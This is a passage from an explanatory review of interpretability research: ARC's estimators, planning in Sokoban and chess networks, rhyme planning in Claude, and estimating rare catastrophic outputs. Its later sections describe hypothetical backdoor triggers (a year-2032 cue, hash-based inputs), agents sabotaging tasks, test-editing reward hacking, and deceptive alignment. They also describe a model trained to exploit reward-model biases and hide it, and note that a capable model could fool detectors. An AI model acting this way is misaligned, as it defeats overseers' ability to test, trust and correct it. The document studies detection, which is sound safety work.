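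At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The researchers conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked, so the method should do worse as networks get deeper and better as they get wider. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

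The cumulant method is particularly good at estimating the chances of rare events. In one test, it estimated how often a neuron in the last layer would go above 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling is useless at that budget for an event that happens once in 500,000 runs, because the samples will almost certainly contain no examples of it. The cumulant method's typical error was under 30% even for events about that rare. ARC hopes eventually to make such estimates for catastrophic actions.

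### Why random weights matter

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimator up to date as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Training can make a few high-order cumulants important. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1 with an average of zero, no two are correlated, and the third is always the product of the first two. A method that tracks only averages and covariances would treat all three as independent, and it would need third-order cumulants to capture the connection. If training created a similar connection among ten neurons, the method would need tenth-order cumulants, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ of those. They are all small enough to ignore in a wide random network, but a few may matter after training, and the estimator would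 need information about which ones to track.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the network being trained no longer had random weights. ARC had reported some progress on trained two-layer networks in November 2025, but it is still far from a general method for trained networks, as the 432-weight network shows.

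### Random products and a failed conjecture

ARC has also been testing its ideas on problems that don't involve training. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers quantities that come from multiplying many random factors, such as the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula. Each clause of the formula involves three yes-or-no variables and rules out one of their eight combinations. With 20 variables and 50 clauses, there are 1,048,576 possible settings. If the clauses were independent, a share of (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 1,320 settings, would satisfy the formula, but the clauses share variables, so the true number for a particular formula may be quite different.

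To improve on that guess, the estimator multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step, because keeping everything would soon take too much memory. It uses information about how the clauses are generated to predict what is likely to matter for later clauses, and drops the rest. The cumulant method similarly alternates between calculating and simplifying.

This approach roughly matches or beats sampling on random formulas and on estimating the probability that all the outputs of a random one-layer network are positive. It does worse on permanents, which count the ways to give each of n workers a different job when a random grid shows who can do which job. The researchers could usually make the approach work when a problem had enough symmetry, which trained networks may lack.

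In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample to their conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, not just as well (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*). As the number of samples grows, sampling's squared error falls in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which has an infinite total. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has errors with a finite total. ARC found such estimators for several problems, including random formulas, but an internal OpenAI model found a case where the general claim fails. The researchers checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean.

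The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling. But ARC had hoped that the stronger conjecture would help with the principle's weak point, its lack of a formal definition of "mechanistic". If such an estimator always existed, AI systems could search for one using a purely mathematical test. Hilton and colleagues consider the result only a minor setback for ARC's overall plan. They spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and now think it was a mistake to put so much effort into a formal problem that AI would probably soon be able to solve.

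### A contest between estimates and samples

In June 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, invited others to improve on the random-network results. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible method would use no sampling.

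The first prize round used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One participant's account, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes improving on plain sampling by adjusting the random inputs so that their statistics match those of the bell curve. This gave about a twentieth of the squared error of a method that uses less computation and tracks only averages and covariances.

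However, published accounts cover only some of the methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by another participant, mentions someone who looked through 1,405 submissions and found 864 that had scored better than their own, almost none of which had a public description.

For the second round, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. Under the conjectured formula, this should help because, with third-order cumulants, (L/n)³ falls from 1/512 for the first round's networks to about 1/262,000 for the second's.

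The change made a large difference. In September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, described a cumulant method that was then about tenth on the public leaderboard and scored about 200 times better than sampling. The original third-order method would have used 3.7 times the permitted computation, so 504aldo compressed the information passed on from earlier layers until the method needed only about a quarter of the limit. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

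To avoid the computation needed to track fourth-order cumulants in full, 504aldo replaced some of them with the covariances multiplied by one number per layer, and chose those numbers to fit eight example networks. This roughly halved the error, but nobody, including 504aldo, has explained why the two quantities are so closely related. ARC would presumably want to know the reason before relying on this shortcut in a trained network.

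### Proofs and leftover errors

Gross and colleagues used another measure, the computation needed to prove a guarantee about a network's accuracy. They wrote 102 kinds of proof about their networks for finding the largest number, and compared how much computation each took with how much accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

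One of the shorter proofs avoids trying every list by reducing them all to worst cases with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one competitor. There are only 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose three numbers from 64. The reduction is possible because the explanation shows that the network's weighing of the numbers doesn't depend on their order.

A proof can lose a lot of accuracy by assuming the worst case. Suppose the explanation leaves out 64 contributions to a score, each of size 0.1, with no pattern in their signs. They will typically partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.8 in size. If the signs haven't been checked, a proof has to allow for all 64 having the same sign, which gives 6.4. If the right answer leads by 3, an estimate based on the typical total would suggest that the network is right, but the proof couldn't guarantee it.

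Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle to scaling this approach to larger networks. Checking every leftover would remove the gap but lose most of the saved computation. In deeper networks, the allowance for errors in one layer also feeds into the next. The cumulant method avoids much of this by presuming independence, but provides no guarantee.

### What worst-case theorems rule out

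Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the hardest cases. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) applies this approach to finding circuits in simple stacks of layers. One of the problems it covers is finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's output. Trying every set quickly becomes impossible, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

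Many problems of finding circuits in a neural network have been proved NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP. Several remain hard even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer would do. Less demanding problems can be much easier, such as finding a circuit that works and has at least one neuron it can't do without. Researchers can put the neurons in order, test the circuit with different numbers of them removed, and repeatedly halve the range until they find a point where removing one more makes it fail. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. But the resulting circuit may be far larger than necessary.

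These theorems rule out a fast tool that finds the smallest circuit in every network, but they don't show that trained networks are among the hard cases. Hardness proofs typically construct networks that encode difficult puzzles, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything similar. Counting the solutions to logical formulas is also extremely hard in the worst case, but ARC can estimate the number well for random formulas.

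The theorems don't settle ARC's bet either. ARC doesn't need the smallest circuit, and its explainer could follow the training run, whereas Adolfi and colleagues assume the researcher starts with a finished network. But the matching sampling principle is meant to hold for every setting of a network's weights, so a different worst-case theorem could refute it.

A proof that an explanation method is efficient wouldn't guarantee that it is practical to run on a large agent. Theorists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Comparing every pair of weights meets that definition, but a network with a trillion weights has about 5 × 10²³ pairs.

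## What has been explained inside learned agents?

ARC measures the resources needed to explain networks that give one answer and stop, whereas an agent acts over many steps. To explain an agent, researchers have to find out whether and how its network takes later steps into account when choosing the current one. They have made the most progress with game-playing agents, the largest of which has about 109 million weights.

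### A program that plays Pong

Penkov and Ramamoorthy (2017), in *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics*, used the same automatic method on simple physical systems and on a trained agent. Their π-machine takes a record of what a system did and looks for a short program that would have done the same. The user chooses which quantities the program can refer to. In these experiments, the program could only add, subtract and scale them. The search works like this:

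1. Start with an empty program.
2. Adjust the numbers in the program until its output is as close as possible to the record.
3. Score the program by its error plus its complexity. Each level of nesting adds 10 to the score, each adjustable number 5, and each variable 1, so lower scores are better.
4. Take the best program so far, find the term to which the error is most sensitive, and replace it with each of the possible operations. Go back to step 2 with the new programs.

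The π-machine found the correct law from one second of simulated motion, in 18 rounds for a pendulum and 146 for an oscillating weight. Penkov and Ramamoorthy then gave it the positions of the ball and both paddles from one game of Pong played by a deep Q-network, which learns to play from the screen by reinforcement learning. After 38 rounds, the π-machine had a program that moves the paddle towards the ball, faster when the gap is larger, with a little damping. An agent following this program had an average score of 11.1 over 100 games, compared with 18.9 for a well-trained network and 9.3 for a human player.

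The π-machine did not examine the network's internals, so its program describes what the network does but not how. Many different mechanisms could move a paddle towards a ball. The researchers also had to know in advance that the positions of the ball and paddles mattered. They attribute the program's lower score to this choice of inputs, since the network received information from the screen that the program didn't.

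### A network that plans its pushes

The learned agent that researchers have explained in the most detail plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well, although they gave it neither a model of what its moves would do nor a search procedure. It solved more levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move, which suggested that it was using the time to plan.

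Most of the network's activations form channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board, and each of the network's three layers has 32 channels. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move.

Waiting might have helped for some other reason, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained two kinds of linear probe on the activations at each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board instead of the activations, so the probes can't have worked out the moves on their own.

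Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board and found that the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network started with an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

To check that the network was using these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then edited the activations to mean "never" along the short route and to direct the agent or box along the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Edits in random directions worked about a third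 of the time at best.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on a standard set of hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. When they tried to make a box go in a particular direction, they succeeded 49% of the time. Some of the failures were attempts to move a box in a direction that would have made the level unsolvable. The success rate was 82.5% if success means changing the box's direction to any alternative that wouldn't obviously make the level unsolvable.

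They also explained an odd habit. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it a little reward. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the circles give it more computing time before a push that it can't undo. Three results support this:

- The plan improved faster while the agent was circling than at similar times in other levels.
- Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles.
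- When they retrained the network with a "do nothing" move that cost less than walking, it often did nothing instead of circling.

Anyone who saw only the agent's moves could easily have taken the circles for a fault.

### How the network extends and prunes a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, directly record future movements. For instance, one channel is active on each square from which a box will later move right.

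To test the labels, the researchers erased what channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the channels from the latest board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which lowered it by 41.3%.

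Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could read off from the weights how one part of the plan affects another. The network builds a plan in roughly these steps:

1. **Start.** Connections that detect boxes, targets and the agent switch on the path channels at nearby squares.
2. **Extend.** Other connections copy activity to the next square along the route, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker connections do the same around corners, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.
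3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which keeps a route from growing through them.
4. **Prune.** If a route hits a wall, the negative activity spreads back along it, through the same connections that extended it. The route fades, and an alternative can take its place.
5. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.
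6. **Act.** A few further channels pick out the next move from the finished plan.

Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. At first, both routes are about equally active. The network's connections slightly favour going down first, so that route suppresses the other within a few steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

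Researchers tested the pruning step on a level where the first route leads into a wall. When they forced the negative activity at the wall to be positive, the network kept the route and planned to push the box through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same edit prevented pruning 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in the channels for about the next ten moves.

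The account also helped fix a weakness. The network had learned on boards 10 squares wide, and on larger boards its plans faded before they reached the target. It failed on simple zigzag levels wider than 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the connections that maintain and extend plans by 1.2, and the network could then solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide. Larger multipliers sometimes left it stuck on a bad route.

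### How this differs from textbook search

A* is a standard method for finding the shortest route. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the smallest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. The Sokoban network has something like each part of this method, but its parts work differently.

| | A* | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps track of | Each position it has reached | The current board, with planned moves marked on the squares |
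| Effects of a move | Exact rules | Learned connections that shift activity by a square, and negative activity at obstacles |
| What it extends next | The most promising partial route | Many partial routes at once, preferably in a straight line |
| What it chooses | The shortest route | The route with the strongest activity, usually the first to connect |

Activity spreads one square at a time, so shorter routes usually connect first, and the network normally finds a short route without measuring its length. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it choose a 13-square route over a 7-square route to the same target, by giving it both routes with all but two squares of each already filled in.

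In 2024 the group tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search, because they couldn't find where it stored a value for each plan. They now think that the strength of the activity along a route serves much the same purpose as a value. If so, the network's learned preferences differ slightly from what training rewarded, because training penalized every step but the values in its plans don't reflect the number of steps. The group found this difference by examining the network's internals. It is harmless here, but safety researchers worry that an agent could learn a more dangerous goal that fits its training equally well.

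### What nobody can explain about it yet

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have only partly reverse-engineered the network. They could not label 21 of its 96 channels. They don't know what determines when it leaves one box to work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change which plan it picks, for no reason they can see.

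Their labels are approximate too. They tried to predict each channel's activity from the board and the agent's later moves, using a linear formula. For channels that record box movements, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.66 with the real activity. The true match is probably better, since the formula couldn't represent plans that the network considered and dropped. But the explanation isn't precise enough to calculate how often the network solves a level, which is what ARC would want.

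The main findings hold for more than one network. Four others with the same design but different random starting weights developed similar path channels and similar connections for extending plans. But the design probably helped the researchers a lot. Each channel is laid out like the board and the same connections apply at every square, so a plan drawn on the board is an obvious thing for the network to learn and for people to look for. The researchers warn that a transformer might learn something quite different.

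### Moving the cheese

A larger network, with 3.5 million weights, finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, correctly predicted this choice in 82.4% of mazes from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split. Guessing "cheese" every time would have been right in 71.4%.

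About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the split 40% of the time when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage also often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

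This gave Mini and colleagues only partial control. The agent ignored some edits, just as it sometimes ignored the cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find. They located one of the agent's goals but did not explain how the agent finds a route to it.

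### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a hand-written search program, but the network plays well without search. Researchers have studied a version with 109 million weights, about the size of GPT-2 small. This network is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so they can examine what it stores at each square.

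In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network they studied solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should treat h4 as important before it moves the knight.

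The researchers made one change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the original run one square at a time. At the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's square (h4 in the example) had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. On average, the most sensitive of the squares not directly involved had less than a third of that effect in log odds.

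They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the weight for this pair to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting all the others to zero usually had a much smaller effect. A simple probe could identify the square of the third move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

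Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves as well, though the seventh seems to be close to the limit. The network also looks ahead along more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to another. Different attention heads mattered in different kinds of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found is most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so an explanation based on it would cover only some of the network's play.

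None of this is a step-by-step account like the one for Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe the algorithm precisely, and they chose positions in which look-ahead was especially likely.

### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network that looks ahead won't necessarily play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to see which move each layer of the chess network would have played. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

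Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles suggested that look-ahead was working normally, but the later layers overrode its result. In 63% of the puzzles, the winning move was still the network's first choice just before its last block of neurons. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with quieter moves. Yet the part of the network that estimates who will win rated the winning move above the move the network chose in 97% of cases.

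Sandmann and colleagues think the late layers have learned to favor cautious play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they edited the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but the edit did more than remove the override. In a broader set of puzzles, the edited network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward attacking play, so making the network attack more should help with many of them, whatever caused the original mistakes.

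The result matters for predicting an agent's behaviour from its circuits, because a researcher who had correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism would still have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar findings in language models, where a middle layer contains the right answer but later layers replace it, for instance because the model tends to agree with the user.

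### From chess to language models

Language models are much larger, and nobody can draw their plans on a board. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) was an early test of whether circuit analysis would work at that size. It examines how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. After identifying the right answer, the model must still find the matching letter.

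The usual tools worked on a model of this size without much change. They identified a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that produce the answer's letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third", which would be enough to choose C. But this explanation only partly held for a slightly different version of the task, in which random letters replaced A, B, C and D.

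The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that leads to it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model represents "rabbit" before starting the second line, then writes a line that ends with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

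One reader of the summary noticed that the model sometimes does the same with arithmetic. It first selects the number that a calculation should end with, then generates steps that lead there, so its written working is misleading.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the poetry result as qualitative and propose much simpler tests for this kind of planning. They try these tests on rhymes and question answering. Simpler tests are useful because Lindsey's team had to train a large set of stand-in features before it could trace anything, and that requirement makes other models hard to check.

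These explanations are also narrower than the one for Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the findings about Haiku come from particular prompts, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. Researchers can identify the connections that extend a route in the Sokoban network, but nobody has shown which connections in Haiku find rhymes in general.

A rhyme is also only a few words away, whereas a language-model agent that repairs software may follow a plan through hundreds of commands. Parts of that plan may be in the agent's notes, in files it has changed, or in activations it recomputes at every step. A tool that finds the next rhyme analyzes a single stretch of text. To follow such a plan, or to find out why an agent misbehaved in a real incident, researchers would have to connect what the model computes at one step with what it wrote many steps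 earlier.

### What a capable agent must contain

Another way to learn about an agent's internals is to prove what they must contain, given what the agent can do. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. By this they mean a good estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. "Well enough" means that for every goal in the range:

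agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance

Here δ is the fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would reach some goal 80% of the time, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

We can recover the model from the agent's choices alone. For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and an agent can choose between two bets: that the door will open at most r times in 100 pushes, or more than r times. A competent agent should choose the second bet when r is 50 and the first when r is 90. By trying many values of r and finding where the agent switches bets, we can estimate the probability the agent assigns to the door opening on a push.

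The good regulator theorem, an influential result from 1970, had seemed to show something similar for anything that controls a system. But Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, notes that the "model" it requires can be trivial. On an easy task, an agent could satisfy the theorem by always doing the same thing.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, so an agent can't avoid needing a model by acting randomly. The new proof also applies to somewhat less capable agents.

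Nayebi's extension allows an agent to do badly on some goals as long as its average shortfall is small, which is closer to how real agents perform. It also shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose two situations look the same now, but an earlier event makes a reward likely in one and unlikely in the other. An agent whose memory doesn't preserve that difference has to make the same choice in both, so it will lose reward in at least one. Similarly, an animal that forages and has to find its way home does better if it keeps track of danger after a predator goes out of sight.

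Nayebi describes two limits of these results. An agent with only one-step goals, such as a thermostat, may not need a model at all. If part of the environment is hidden, different hidden rules can produce exactly the same observations, so even a very capable agent may not know which rules are real. It needs to know only what it is likely to observe after each action.

### Present but not necessarily readable

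These theorems show that certain information is somewhere in the agent, but not where it is or whether anyone could recognise it. Richens and colleagues' method would recover the same model from any two agents that behave identically. The theorem would therefore still apply if someone scrambled an agent's weights beyond reading without changing its behaviour, as in the cryptographic objection to ARC's plan.

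Nayebi also shows that if two agents solve the same tasks with as little internal machinery as possible, a mapping exists that translates each agent's internal states into the other's. This might help with readability and seems to support universality, but in general the mapping could be too complicated to help anyone understand either agent. Nayebi argues that in modern deep networks it is at most linear. The result may not apply directly to real networks, though, because they often do the same job several times over. For example, the maze network tracks the cheese in at least 11 channels, and the Sokoban network has several channels for each direction.

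The theorems do give researchers a reason to look for a world model in a general agent, and a way to check one they think they have found. If the model they read from the activations disagrees with the one they recover from the agent's choices, they have probably misread the activations. But a world model doesn't show what an agent is trying to do. An agent that solves Sokoban levels and one that deliberately makes them unsolvable would both need to predict what happens when they push a box.

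## How complete must an explanation be to help with safety?

An agent that only occasionally made Sokoban levels unsolvable on purpose would be hard to catch by watching it play. If it sabotaged an average of 3 levels in a million, it would still have about a 5% chance of finishing a million test levels without sabotaging any. After a test with no sabotage, testers could be fairly confident only that the rate was below 3 in a million, so the agent might still sabotage as many as 3,000 of the next billion levels. Even this limit assumes that the later levels resemble the test levels.

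An agent that can recognise tests breaks that assumption. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that works out the current year from whatever it reads, and behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some news articles, but a capable model might notice that other details don't fit. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function would be even harder to find by testing. The function scrambles an input into a string of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to find an input that produces a long run of zeros. If the model behaved badly only on such inputs, testers could search for a very long time without finding one.

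The main argument that safety needs a nearly complete explanation is that the trigger could be in any part of the network that nobody has explained. Even explaining every part separately wouldn't be enough. Winer, writing for ARC, points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception depends on how the parts interact. He wants to break a network into simple pieces that also "can't conspire against you".

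### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC hopes that understanding a network's structure can make up for the samples nobody can collect. In an example from ARC, a detector labels an agent's output catastrophic only if three conditions are all true. Each is true for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore

1/10⁶ × 1/10⁶ × 1/10⁶ = 1/10¹⁸

Seeing the event once by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, or about 32 years at a billion runs per second. But a few million runs are enough to estimate roughly how often each of the three conditions is true, and multiplying those estimates gives the event's approximate probability.

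The calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If one input in 10 billion contains something that makes all three true at once, such as a phrase an attacker has discovered, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in 10 billion, or 100 million times the estimate. Yet each condition would be true 1.0001 times in a million instead of once, a difference too small to detect in a few million runs. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from understanding the network and its inputs. This is especially hard for agents, because some of their inputs come from people who want them to fail, and one mistaken conclusion can affect many later steps.

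The estimate also applies only to the chosen inputs. When someone in Hilton's audience asked how testers would find inputs that include the trigger, Hilton suggested randomising the details they can't get right. They might not know who will be president in 2032, for example, but if they try enough names, a few of the documents should be convincing. An estimator might then detect three neurons that each check one detail, and calculate that the model would misbehave if all three were active, even without a document that activates all three. This could work well for triggers that testers can roughly imagine, but it is less clear how it would help with others.

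ARC also acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. The estimate would then count some catastrophes as safe outputs.

### Estimating rare outputs in small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's first choice for the next token was one particular token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as English words in random order.

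The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true token probabilities, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They compared four estimation methods with ordinary sampling. Each method could use only about as much computation as 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually miss a chosen token.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the token is more common, then correct for the change. For example, suppose the model outputs the token only when the input starts with a word that normally comes first one time in a million. If the altered distribution puts that word first half the time, each success counts as 1/500,000 of a success, and the average is the correct one in a million. The simpler method adjusts the chances of each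 input token separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods don't need to find any input that produces the token. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. A sorting trick lets it count the successes without checking every combination.

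The searches generally gave the best estimates, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Naive sampling and the bell curve did worst. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that don't search, because a search fails whenever the bad inputs are too hard to find, as they would be if a hash function triggered the bad behavior.

In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the searches often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. They also criticise Wu and Hilton's scoring because it adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

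Their own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with activations from ordinary runs, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats these steps with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

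Quadratic logit decomposition could score best when underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which mostly made its estimates too high. Someone checking for catastrophic risks might prefer overestimates. But the same assumption can produce a dangerously low estimate, as it would with the attacker's phrase in ARC's example.

None of these methods explains much about the network. Even those that use its activations take them only from the end of the calculation, and Hilton hopes that later methods will make more use of the intermediate layers. The experiments show that estimators can beat naive sampling on rare outputs of trained transformers, but they don't yet show that a mechanistic explanation helps.

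### Succeeding for the usual reasons

ARC has also considered using explanations to check a model's behaviour on one input at a time. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward when its program passes a set of tests. Its programs usually pass because they work, but one might pass because the agent has edited the tests. The reward is the same in both cases. If researchers had a good explanation of why the agent's programs usually pass, they could check whether it also accounts for this pass, and so catch cheating of a kind that nobody had thought of.

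ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer writes that it would solve both reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers didn't intend, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to avoid correction. But he admits that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he can't begin to describe how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well.

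It is hard to decide when two successes happen for the same reason. If the explanation is very detailed, an agent that honestly solves a problem with an unfamiliar algorithm will set off a false alarm. If it is as loose as "the agent made the tests pass", it also covers cheating. An incomplete explanation would also be a problem because cheating might use an unexplained part of the network, and it would be hard to tell whether that part was working as usual.

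### Leads for investigators

An investigator can use a much less complete explanation, even one that is often wrong, if there is a way to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned activations into written descriptions that captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions often included false claims about the text the model was reading, but their general themes were more reliable. Claims that recurred at several positions in a text were more likely to be true.

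These descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, they suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian long before it replied. The researchers suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, without needing to know how the model identifies Russian speakers.

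In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's answer. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive. They then traced the model's features with a different technique and found that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied more on that result than on the tool's.

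They also tested the descriptions on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal. This model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

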